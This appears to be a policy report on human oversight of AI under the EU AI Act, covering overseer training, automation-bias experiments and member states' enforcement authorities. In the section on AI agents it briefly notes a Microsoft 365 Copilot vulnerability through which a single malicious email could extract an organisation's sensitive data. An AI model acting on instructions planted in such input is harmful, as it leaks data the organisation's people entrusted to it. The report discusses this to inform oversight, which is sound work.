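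There is good reason to expect this kind of practice to work better than a lecture, because someone who has only been told that a system makes errors has never seen one, yet has to recognise it among hundreds of correct outputs. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers did the opposite and used the first ten cases to establish the system's credibility. A supplier's demonstration where nothing goes wrong could have a similar effect on a bank's staff.

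The loan officer might practise on old applications, some with scores the bank has deliberately corrupted, and get an explanation after each decision of what she missed. The bank would have to construct many of these cases, since its own records contain few refusals known to be wrong. It would also need to learn from the provider how the model tends to fail, and to update the exercises when the model changes.

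### Knowing that the system is biased

The experiment closest to the loan officer's situation tested knowledge rather than training. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Each professional saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair.

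The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that involved repaying borrowed money. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

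The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had. Those with the generic AI were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and they could see how much weight it gave to each characteristic. Yet they were just as likely to follow its advice as the other group was to follow the fair AI's. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

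Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not deferring blindly. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. People overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more when it agreed with them. Training against automation bias would be the wrong remedy, because a loan officer who has learned to distrust the system may replace its ratings with her own prejudices.

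Money may explain part of the result. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, including the discriminatory one, so a professional who overrode it to be fair probably gave up income. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

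A course could provide some of that guidance, but it will have little effect if the employer's targets conflict with what it teaches. Sterz and colleagues describe this as a role conflict, in which the same person must use the system to do her ordinary work and also protect others from it. A loan officer with sales targets is in that position. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission body, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

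### Changing the job instead of the person

Some remedies change the order of the task. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing overseers the AI's output only after they have formed their own view, because seeing a score first draws their attention to whatever supports it. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) offers some support. Physicians in its experiments rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one, but they were more susceptible to wrong suggestions when they saw the output early and had little help interpreting it.

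The order may matter less for average results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis as both a first and a second opinion. Forming an independent view also takes time. A bank that allows its loan officer two minutes per application in practice makes her start from the score.

Explanations are a less promising remedy, even though Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an aid to overseers. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also cites, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations, so teaching people to read them may not protect against a system's errors.

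Before the AI Act, Ben Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they rested on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people are able to oversee algorithms effectively. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote his warning that such policies create a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid blame for the harm. Green wanted evidence that people can oversee algorithms before a government relies on them to do so, but the Act does not require such evidence from deployers.

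Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. Where the AI was better than the people, adding people made the results worse. This will presumably happen in more tasks as models improve.

Despite this finding, an overseer can be worth having without raising average accuracy, provided that she stops the rare decisions that would do serious harm. But the finding gives reason to doubt that a bank can simply tell its staff to question the system more often. If the system is usually right and the staff cannot tell when it is wrong, many of their corrections will be mistakes.

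### How would anyone know that an overseer is competent?

Researchers have developed many questionnaires to measure AI literacy, most of which ask people to rate themselves. Nama (2026) points out in *Agentic Literacy Debt* that Lintner's 2024 systematic review of these scales found none that had been tested for cross-cultural validity, so there was no evidence that the same score means the same thing in different countries. If a regulator used such a scale to compare bank staff in Portugal and Finland, it could not tell whether a difference in scores came from skill or from how people answer questionnaires.

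Clerc and colleagues later found another reason for caution. They gave their pupils a questionnaire about generative AI before the science problems, and the scores had almost no correlation with the pupils' marks (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). The scores also did not reliably predict who would reject a bad prompt. Nobody had formally validated the questionnaire for that age group, so this is weak evidence about any better measure, but it fits with what Fernandes and colleagues found in adults.

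An employee's work is no longer a reliable way to judge their competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) observes that a novice with AI assistance can produce work that looks like an expert's. A loan officer's well-written justification for a refusal may therefore show that she understands the case, or that she asked a chatbot to write it.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways auditors could check human oversight. With a checklist, the auditor asks whether the overseer has received training and heard about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. With an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while the auditor records how many faulty outputs they detect and whether they override the right ones.

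The checklist is easy to apply, but an overseer could pass it and still miss every error. The test measures whether overseers catch errors, but it requires experts in designing such studies, and its results may not apply in other settings. It is also unclear how often a deployer should repeat it when software or staff change. Langer and colleagues expect some combination of the two, and warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Bauer similarly argues that a regulator can see that a bank has assigned someone and trained her, but not whether she would overrule the system.

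Without waiting for a standard, a bank could slip a few applications with known faults into a loan officer's normal work and count how many she catches. The count would show whether her training had worked. It would also reflect the effects of time pressure and sales targets, which a classroom exam would miss. Until a good external test exists, this seems the most useful measure.

### When the AI acts over many steps

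In all these experiments, a person looks at an output and decides what to do with it. AI agents do not fit this pattern because they take actions to reach a goal with little supervision. Suppose the bank's agent collects an applicant's documents, queries a credit register, calculates a score and emails a refusal. If it confuses two people with the same name when it queries the register, it may still carry out every later step correctly, and the loan officer who reads the final email will see nothing wrong.

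Nama argues that AI literacy teaching assumes users can evaluate what the system does, reverse a bad decision and remain in control, and that AI agents undermine all three assumptions. The user may not see most of an agent's steps and may be unable to undo some of them, such as a payment. The overseer then loses both what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and what they call causal power, however well she understands AI.

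Some errors may also be visible only across many decisions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and stocked what people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. By the end of the month, the shop had lost money. A person approving each sale separately might have let most of them through.

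Supervising such a system requires different skills. Nama's list includes understanding what authority one is delegating, monitoring and constraining what the agent does, and recognising that outsiders can manipulate it through the data it reads. Through one vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, an attacker could extract an organisation's sensitive data with a single malicious email. According to Nama, three prominent AI literacy frameworks, including UNESCO's 2024 framework for students, do not cover delegation to agents or oversight of them. His list is a conceptual proposal, and he offers no experiment showing that people can learn these skills or that learning them prevents harm.

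The agent's design limits what training can achieve here. Nama notes that agents keep detailed logs for developers to use in debugging, while users typically grant access through a single "Allow" button. The loan officer would do better with an agent that pauses before sending a refusal and shows her which records it used. She could then be trained to check the record that matters.

Clearer reasoning from the AI system might improve oversight a little. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' trust in an agentic and a non-agentic system. Physicians wrongly distrusted 4.6% of correct outputs from the agentic system, compared with 52.9% from the non-agentic one, and wrongly trusted 23.9% of incorrect outputs, compared with 27.4%. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore in accepting correct outputs. The physicians were also only judging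 outputs, which is the easier part of supervising an agent.

The AI Act may not require a competent overseer for many AI agents. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that they are not necessarily high-risk. The researchers also consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems built to work largely without people.

### Which training is worth requiring?

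Practice in finding a system's actual errors, with feedback, seems the training most likely to improve oversight, though the evidence for it is thin and mixed. The evidence for expertise in the subject is stronger, but it comes mostly from comparing people with different amounts of experience. No short course can supply that expertise, so an employer can get it only by choosing people experienced in the subject as overseers and keeping them in practice.

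General AI literacy courses can make people more questioning in the short term and may help them use good AI advice. There is no good evidence that these courses enable professionals to reliably reject bad advice, and just telling people about automation bias or a system's known biases seems even less effective. There are proposals for what to teach people who supervise AI agents, but hardly any results on whether that training works.

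In the most useful missing study, researchers would randomly assign overseers of a real high-risk system to practice on its errors, a general course or no training, then plant faults in their work some months later. Without such a study, legislators cannot know how many hours of training to require, or whether to measure training in hours at all. They still have reason to prefer the system-specific duty in Article 26(2) to the general one in Article 4, provided that deployers treat authority and support as seriously as training.

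## How differently are member states applying the AI rules?

From December 2027, an authority in each member state will have to judge whether the people overseeing a bank's AI systems are competent. For much of 2026, it was unclear in many states which authority would do this. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. Most missed the deadline. Those that have acted have chosen very different supervisors, and not all of them have set a fine for firms that provide no training.

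### How many states have named their authorities?

The lowest count comes from the Commission's list of single points of contact, the authorities that deal with the public and with other governments on their country's behalf. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) counted eight of a possible 27 entries in March 2026. An undated version in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also has eight, and marks three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

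The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, looked at national laws and announcements instead. Its findings as of 17 June 2026 are below.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| A bill, an announcement or only one authority (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
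| No authority designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Each count includes at least one country that the other leaves out. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta have no entry on the Commission's list, although the Institute found that they had designated their authorities. Latvia has an entry, but the Institute found only a ministry report suggesting the listed body for the job. Germany's law took effect on 29 July, which raises the Institute's count from nine to at least ten. Poland may have followed, since its lower house adopted a bill on 11 June.

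Sources appear to disagree about whether Denmark has a national AI supervisor. The Institute describes a Danish law, in force since 2 August 2025, that made the Agency for Digital Government the coordinating supervisor. But according to B.T.'s newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), Denmark had still not named a national supervisor a year later and lacked a route for complaints. Both accounts could be right, since the 2025 law may cover only some of the Act's duties. Either way, a Dane who wanted to complain about an untrained overseer in August 2026 would have had trouble finding out where to do so.

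Counts of authorities vary much more than counts of states. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 72 bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS counted every authority that already checks products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, so its total includes the Greek recycling agency.

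Neither figure is a good guide to how many authorities are ready to work. Cabas Arráiz named central authorities for Austria, Belgium and Estonia, where the Institute had found no appointment in June. CMS wrote that all member states had notified the Commission of their authorities, which is hard to reconcile with a list that leaves most countries blank.

The Commission may open an infringement procedure, which can end in the Court of Justice, against a state that fails to designate an authority. It is unclear whether it has opened one, but Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, has written to governments to request a full list of authorities and what each one covers, along with details of their resources and of national penalties. Governments also compared their experience of AI literacy and market surveillance at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, according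 to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Five countries compared

A growing share of national AI legislation exists to apply the Act. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half do this. He concluded that national enforcement is now a bigger challenge for the single market than national rules are. Enforcement varies widely, for example between Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Bulgaria.

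**Germany** has a detailed law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). The Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, supervises any AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises AI systems that banks use in direct connection with a regulated financial activity. A German bank may therefore have two supervisors for the same AI literacy duty. BaFin would check the training of a loan officer who uses a credit-scoring system. The Bundesnetzagentur seems to be responsible for checking the training of a marketing assistant who uses a chatbot, because the chatbot has no direct connection with lending.

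Supervision of the public sector is more fragmented. Each of Germany's 16 federal states chooses who supervises its own public bodies. The industry association KI Bundesverband warned in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) that a company selling AI to schools across the country might have to negotiate with 16 authorities. For federal tax authorities, the Bundesnetzagentur can use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case, even though it is responsible for the tax authorities.

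A new centre at the Bundesnetzagentur coordinates these authorities and promotes consistent answers to legal questions. But the law provides no binding way to settle disagreements between the authorities, according to *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur could disagree on how much training is enough, and neither could overrule the other.

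German law also has no fine for breaching Article 4. Its own offences, which carry fines of up to €50,000, include withholding documents from an authority and failing to explain a decision to the person it affects. For other breaches, the law relies on the fines that the AI Act sets directly, which do not cover Article 4 either. Authorities can still investigate a bank that does not train its staff, and can presumably order it to do so.

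This gap may be an unintended result of timing. The German parliament adopted the law on 11 June 2026, before the amended AI Act began to require penalties for "any infringement". The German list of offences still refers to the Act's 2024 version.

Once Article 26(2) applies, German authorities will be able to fine a bank, but not a welfare office, for assigning an incompetent overseer, because the German law rules out all fines against public bodies. Simmons & Simmons doubts that the AI Act allows this, since Article 99(8) arguably lets governments limit such fines but not abolish them. For overseers, this exemption matters more than the lack of a fine for breaching Article 4, because public offices make some of the decisions that can harm people most.

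In its bill, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, the German government planned 33.2 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur for this work, with direct staff costs of about €3.7 million a year. According to a later Bundestag document, parliament added two posts and €362,000 a year, plus €4 million in non-staff costs spread over 2027 to 2030. The industry association Bitkom counted just over 60 additional staff across all German authorities.

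The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) says it now also polices banned practices and transparency duties in its areas, receives complaints for the whole country and runs a sandbox where companies can test AI systems under supervision. With so much else to do, it seems unlikely that many of its 35 or so people will spend their time examining training courses.

**Italy** chose its supervisors much earlier. Its law has been in force since 10 October 2025 and makes the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market surveillance authority. The same article also names the Bank of Italy and the securities and insurance regulators, according to CMS, so the Bank of Italy would presumably supervise loan officers' training. The law leaves further rules, including those on penalties, to government decrees, so it does not itself set the penalty for a bank that neglects this training.

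**Spain** moved first, setting up a dedicated agency for supervising AI, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act existed. By June 2026 AESIA was a designated market surveillance authority, but the national law that would settle its tasks was still a draft. In a version of the draft described by CMS, AESIA would enforce most of the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for several groups of high-risk systems. AI literacy is not among these tasks, so it is unclear who would check the training at a Spanish firm that uses nothing riskier than a chatbot.

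**The Netherlands** published its draft law only in April 2026. Under the draft, ten existing authorities would share the work, including the data protection authority, the financial markets regulator and the central bank. The data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate would coordinate the others. The Future of Life Institute calls this model decentralised, while Cabas Arráiz lists it as centralised under the data protection authority.

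**Bulgaria** is one of the slowest member states to apply the rules. In June 2026, the Ministry of Electronic Governance was coordinating implementation, but the government had appointed neither a market surveillance authority nor a notifying authority. Cabas Arráiz still classed the country's arrangements as undefined on 1 September. Article 4 has applied to both Bulgarian and German banks since February 2025, but Bulgaria had no AI supervisor to enforce it.

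| Country | National law | Who checks a bank's AI training | Fine for breaching Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | In force since 29 July 2026 | BaFin for financial uses, Bundesnetzagentur for others | None |
| Italy | In force since 10 October 2025 | Probably the Bank of Italy for financial uses | Left to government decrees |
| Spain | Draft in June 2026 | Unclear | No national law in force |
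| Netherlands | Draft in June 2026 | One or more of ten proposed authorities | No national law in force |
| Bulgaria | None in June 2026 | No authority appointed | No national law in force |

Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. Hungary chose a government minister as its market surveillance authority. This is an odd choice, particularly if the minister ever has to judge another ministry's overseers, because the AI Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial.

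A country's choice of authority is likely to affect which questions a bank has to answer. A cybersecurity agency might ask whether the loan officer overseeing the AI can recognise manipulated input, while a data protection authority might start with whether she understands what personal data the model uses. A central bank already examines lending and knows what a sound credit decision looks like. All three approaches are reasonable, but the same loan officer could satisfy one authority but not another.

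### What must regulators know themselves?

The AI Act specifies the expertise of regulators in more detail than the competence of overseers. Article 70(3), as reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, requires governments to give their authorities adequate money, staff, technology and infrastructure. Each authority must have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. They must also know the relevant standards and laws. Governments must review these requirements every year.

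Article 70 does not specify how many staff are enough. Thirty-five posts might satisfy it in Germany, while a small country could argue that three are enough. The staff must be permanently available, so a government cannot meet the requirement with consultants alone.

German authorities that lack expertise can bring in outsiders to help with technical work, consult the EU's scientific panel of AI experts, and ask the coordination centre for help with complex decisions. But the chamber that supervises sensitive uses, such as policing and border control, consists of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and two vice-presidents, who sit on it by virtue of their office. Simmons & Simmons reports that the chamber's qualification requirements raised concerns during the legislative process.

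An authority without enough expertise can check whether a loan officer attended a course, but not whether she catches faulty credit scores. It will probably accept attendance lists as proof of competence, even if Article 26(2) requires more.

Under Article 70(6), governments must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff and assess whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board for discussion and possible recommendations. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025, when many governments did not yet have an authority to report on. The next are due on 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules begin to apply to credit scoring, which leaves little time to hire staff if the reports show a shortage.

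Governments have a reason to be generous in these assessments because they are judging budgets they set themselves. In Germany, the authorities submit most of their reports under the Act through the Bundesnetzagentur, but the federal digital ministry is responsible for the report on resources. Article 70(6) does not require governments to publish their resource reports, so outsiders may not be able to compare a well-staffed authority with one that has very few staff.

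### What do authorities tell organisations about AI literacy?

Official advice on training differs less than enforcement does. The Dutch data protection authority issued a guide in January 2025, and the Commission published questions and answers on AI literacy that May. Both predate the 2026 amendment, while Germany's Bundesnetzagentur has updated its guidance to the new wording of Article 4. All three bodies let organisations choose the form of training and say it should suit the person's job and the risks of the system. The Commission and the Bundesnetzagentur also agree that organisations need neither a certificate nor a special AI officer, and both favour keeping internal records.

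Member states differ most clearly on how much training is enough. On a page about AI skills written before Article 4 was amended, the European Commission tells organisations to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy. The Dutch guide was based on the same requirement. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur follows the amended article and asks for no particular level. If a bank with branches in both countries follows the Dutch guide, it may therefore aim higher than the law now requires, while its German branch could provide less training and still comply.

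Advice on checking results also differs. In its questions and answers, the Commission told organisations that Article 4 does not oblige them to measure what employees know. The Dutch authority recommends a multi-year plan with four steps: identifying the AI systems and the people who use them, setting goals, carrying out the measures and evaluating them. The Bundesnetzagentur also recommends regularly evaluating whether training has met its objectives. These positions are compatible because the Commission was describing a legal duty, while the two national authorities were recommending good practice. But a manager who read only the Commission's answer might skip evaluation, the only step that could show whether a course had worked.

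The German regulator also warns that a lack of AI literacy can breach the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, and therefore recommends keeping good records. Since German law has no fine for breaching Article 4, a German bank may worry more about customers' claims for damages than about its supervisor.

Organisations can find examples to copy in the Commission's collection of more than 40 training initiatives from companies and public bodies. The Commission checks contributions for transparency and reliability but does not evaluate them. It warns that copying one does not create a presumption of compliance with Article 4, so a bank that adopted a published course in full could still have to justify it to a national authority.

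None of this advice sets out what the overseer of a credit-scoring system should be able to do. The Bundesnetzagentur comes closest by recommending role-specific training as the last of three stages, but it leaves the content of that training to the organisation. A bank preparing for Article 26(2) therefore has to work out what the harder standard requires largely on its own.

Germany offers a fair amount of free help with the general part. About 100 AI trainers in a national network of hubs for small and medium-sized firms run workshops, demonstrations and checks of how ready a firm is for AI. The Bundesnetzagentur also points organisations to free online courses from AI Campus and the appliedAI Institute for Europe, and its service desk offers an online tool for estimating a system's risk level. EU-supported European Digital Innovation Hubs provide training and advice in other countries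 too, so a small firm in a member state that is behind on the rules may still have help.

### Where do countries start from?

Member states began with very different levels of experience. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 42% of Danish businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 5.2% in Romania. Eurostat also reported that in 2023, about 83% of people aged 16 to 74 in the Netherlands had at least basic digital skills, compared with 36% in Bulgaria and 28% in Romania. The EU average was 56%.

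Given these figures, Romania probably has fewer overseers to train than Denmark in proportion to its size, and its authorities have fewer deployers to check. But a Romanian bank can also draw on fewer colleagues, trainers and potential recruits who have seen an AI system fail at work. If its staff lack basic digital skills, a course has to teach those first, so it will cover less in the same number of hours. A purely national standard set to suit local conditions could make this gap permanent.

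Governments with more digital experience have not necessarily acted faster, however. The Netherlands had the highest share of people with basic digital skills in 2023 but still had no AI supervision law in June 2026. Estonia, well known for its digital public services, had not designated any authority, while Hungary and Cyprus had. In Denmark, the country where businesses use AI most, it was still unclear in August 2026 who supervised AI.

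### What does nobody measure?

Nobody publishes comparable figures on how competent overseers are in each country. Eurostat's data on business use shows whether a company uses AI, but not who oversees it. Its skills figures are based on what people report doing with computers and online, and someone can be good at online banking without being able to tell when a credit score is wrong. No EU-wide data shows how many overseers there are, how often they override a system, or whether they are right to do so.

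This is partly because the duty to appoint competent overseers does not yet apply, and partly because there is no agreed way to measure their competence. Until there is, the number of designated authorities will probably remain the main public measure of national progress, although it does not show how a loan officer, for example, responds to a faulty credit score.

Some comparable information may become available from December 2027. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score customers' credit, will then have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Under Article 27, they must describe in the assessment how they will put human oversight into practice, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission opened a draft template for these assessments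 to public comment until 15 January 2027. Banks in all 27 countries will fill in the same form, so authorities could compare how banks say they organise oversight, but not how many faulty scores their overseers catch.

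## Why do member states differ in applying EU law?

Member states applied EU law unevenly long before the AI Act. Political scientists have studied the problem for decades, mostly in fields such as labour and environmental law. They disagree about whether governments that break EU rules are mainly unwilling to follow them or mainly unable to. The difference matters for AI training duties because the threat of a fine may persuade an unwilling government to comply, but it won't help authorities that cannot recruit the experts they need.

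### Unwilling or unable?

Political scientists in the enforcement school stress unwillingness, as Börzel explains in *Why Noncompliance* (2021). They assume that a government follows a rule if the rule suits it or if breaking the rule would leave it worse off, so monitoring and fines should improve compliance. Those in the management school, who stress inability, assume that governments usually want to keep their commitments but may lack staff, money or expertise, or may not understand what a vague rule requires.

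Either unwillingness or inability can often explain a single failure to apply EU law. A 1991 directive gave towns until the end of 2000 to treat their waste water properly, but almost two decades later some eighty Italian urban areas still did not. Italy may have preferred to spend the money on something else, or its municipalities may have been unable to plan and build the plants. The two explanations are easier to tell apart across many laws, because unwillingness and inability would produce different patterns of failure.

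| Problem | If governments are unwilling | If governments are unable |
|---|---|---|
| Late national law | Mostly where the rule is expensive or politically unwelcome | Also where the rule is cheap and nobody objects to it |
| Incorrect national law | Gaps in the provisions that would cost most | Misunderstandings, or EU wording copied without adapting it |
| Weak enforcement | Inspectors go easy on influential groups | Too few inspectors, or inspectors who don't know what to look for |

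A member state's unwillingness to apply EU law is hard to separate from its inability to do so. A government that refuses for years to fund an inspectorate, for example, ends up unable to enforce the law.

### Six labour laws in fifteen countries

The best-known study of what happens inside governments, *Complying with Europe* (Falkner, Treib and colleagues, 2005), traced how the then fifteen member states applied six labour directives, on subjects such as working time, parental leave and part-time work, giving 90 cases. It drew on about 180 interviews with officials, interest groups and labour inspectors (Falkner, 2003, *Comparing Europeanisation Effects*), so it did not have to rely on governments' own claims that they had complied.

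Governments often complied with EU law late or badly. *Problems of Operationalisation and Data in EU Compliance Research* (Hartlapp and Falkner, 2008) puts the average delay before national law was essentially correct at almost three years. In 44% of the cases, the national measures were still flawed years after the deadline.

No single cause explained these failures. Two factors that scholars had expected to cause trouble explained little across the 90 cases. One was a poor fit between a directive and existing national law, which makes change harder, and the other was having many parties or institutions that could block a new law. Börzel, however, lists several studies that do link a poor fit to more breaches. In *Worlds of compliance*, Falkner, Hartlapp and Treib concluded that the leading theories were only "sometimes-true", because a factor that decided the outcome in one group of countries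 could be irrelevant in another.

The team therefore classified countries by how they typically deal with EU directives. The version of this classification in Falkner, Hartlapp and colleagues' *In Search of the Worlds of Compliance* (2007) has four groups, or "worlds".

| World | What typically happens | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Law observance | Complying usually overrides domestic objections, and enforcement works | Denmark, Finland, Sweden |
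| Domestic politics | Parties and interest groups fight over each directive, but enforcement of the resulting law generally works | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, United Kingdom |
| Transposition neglect | Officials often do nothing until the Commission steps in | France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal |
| Dead letters | Politics decides what the law contains, and weak courts and inspectorates then leave it without effect | Czech Republic, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia |

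If the typology is right, both unwillingness and inability keep member states from applying EU law, but in different countries and at different stages. EU pressure might help get a labour law through the Austrian parliament, where the obstacle is political, but it would help a Hungarian worker whose labour inspectorate is ineffective much less.

The groups have not been stable, however. In 2005 there were three, with Ireland and Italy in the neglect group. The team then studied how four countries in Central and Eastern Europe had applied three directives, added a fourth group, the "world of dead letters", to describe what they found, and moved Ireland and Italy into it. Because two of the fifteen original countries changed groups within two years, the typology is a shaky basis for predicting what any one country will do.

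Dimiter Toshkov tested the original three groups against opinion surveys and figures on late transposition. He found that the Nordic countries had distinctly high levels of trust, but that the other two groups differed little. Falkner and her colleagues replied that they had classified typical processes rather than results. They argued that a social democratic government may welcome one directive and resist the next, and that yearly averages over hundreds of directives would hide this. The reply is fair, but it makes the typology hard to refute. If neither surveys nor overall results count as a proper test, the groups can be tested only with more interviews of the kind that produced them.

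### Does administrative capacity explain who breaks the rules?

Börzel's database covers 13,367 cases between 1978 and 2017 in which the Commission sent a government a "reasoned opinion", a formal statement of how that government has broken EU law. If the government still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. The Commission referred about 30% of the cases to the Court.

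Börzel compared the fifteen older member states from 1979 to 2012. Countries with better bureaucracies received fewer reasoned opinions, about 4% fewer for each extra point on a two-digit scale of bureaucratic quality. National income per head made no significant difference. France and Italy are rich but had records about as bad as those of Greece and Portugal. Her explanation is that compliance depends on how efficiently a state uses its money and staff. A large budget for AI supervision would therefore help less if the authorities that share the work cannot coordinate.

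But unwillingness also mattered. Countries with more votes in the Council received more reasoned opinions, which Börzel attributes to their ability to resist pressure. More surprisingly, countries whose citizens were more hostile to the EU received fewer. She argues that their governments can tell the others during negotiations that voters at home will not accept an expensive law, and so get one that is easier to follow. Her model of a compliant country is Denmark, which has a sceptical public, an efficient bureaucracy and few votes.

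This finding is a reason not to treat a clean compliance record as proof that a law is effective, because governments can also improve compliance by requiring less. For example, legislators made the AI literacy duty much harder to breach when they softened it in 2026.

A common objection to the capacity explanation is that it is circular. A researcher sees that a country enforces a directive badly, infers that its administration is weak, and then uses that weakness to explain the bad enforcement. Börzel mostly avoids this problem because she measured bureaucratic quality with the International Country Risk Guide, whose country ratings do not depend on EU infringements. Falkner and her colleagues have a weaker defence. They say that classifying countries by results would be circular, and that they classified them by process instead. But they found their main explanation for the Nordic record,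 a culture of compliance, in the same interviews they used to describe that record.

Börzel's result rests largely on differences between countries, so it does not show that a country which improves its bureaucracy will break fewer rules. She also points out that ratings of bureaucracies correlate closely with measures of respect for the rule of law. The Nordic countries score high on both, and fifteen countries are too few to say with confidence which of the two explains why they break so few rules.

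### What infringement figures leave out

A more basic problem with all such counts is that they include only breaches the Commission has noticed and chosen to pursue. Hartlapp and Falkner could estimate how many breaches these counts leave out, because the labour law team had independently established which of the 90 cases involved a breach. The Commission had opened proceedings in only 60% of the cases that did.

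The Commission was more likely to act against late reporting than against faulty laws. It acted in 40 of the 42 cases where a government failed to report its national law on time, but in only 22 of the 43 where the law was significantly wrong. Officials can easily see whether a government has sent in a law, while judging its content takes legal and linguistic expertise that the Commission has in short supply. For the directive on part-time work, the researchers found six breaches but no proceedings.

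The gap between the breaches the team found and the official figures also varied by country. Every breach found in France and Italy had led to proceedings, while Spain, Ireland, Finland and Sweden had worse records than the official figures suggested. Finland and Sweden are two of the three countries in the "world of law observance", so part of their good reputation may come from the Commission scrutinising them less. Hartlapp and Falkner acknowledge, however, that six directives per country are too few to prove a general bias.

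Börzel replies that nobody has shown a systematic bias towards particular countries. In 2007 she surveyed legal experts at the 15 governments' offices in Brussels, and 14 replied. More than two-thirds saw no such bias, and their lists of the best and worst performers matched the Commission's figures. This is somewhat reassuring, but experts whose job includes handling infringement cases are likely to know those figures already. They also have no special knowledge of what happens in workplaces in their own country. Börzel accepts that the true number of breaches is unknown. She claims only that the cases she counts are important and that no better source covers so many countries and years.

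The figures have probably become harder to interpret since then. In *A causal loop?*, Falkner finds signs that the Commission has limited capacity to sue governments and a new strategy for choosing when to do so. It has brought far fewer proceedings since the early 2010s, so a falling count may mean only that it is pursuing fewer breaches. It can still examine the content of national laws closely. The European Commission (2024) described, in a report on the single market, a directive for which 23 member states needed further enforcement action before their rules fully conformed.

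### From the statute book to the workplace

Researchers distinguish legal compliance, meaning that national law matches the EU rule, from practical compliance, meaning that authorities and the people the rule addresses act on it. The distinction became important when eight Central and Eastern European countries joined the EU in 2004, followed by Bulgaria and Romania in 2007. The Commission has brought fewer cases against most of these countries than against most older members, although many observers had expected their administrations to struggle. Sceptics suspected that the new members were passing laws promptly and then ignoring them.

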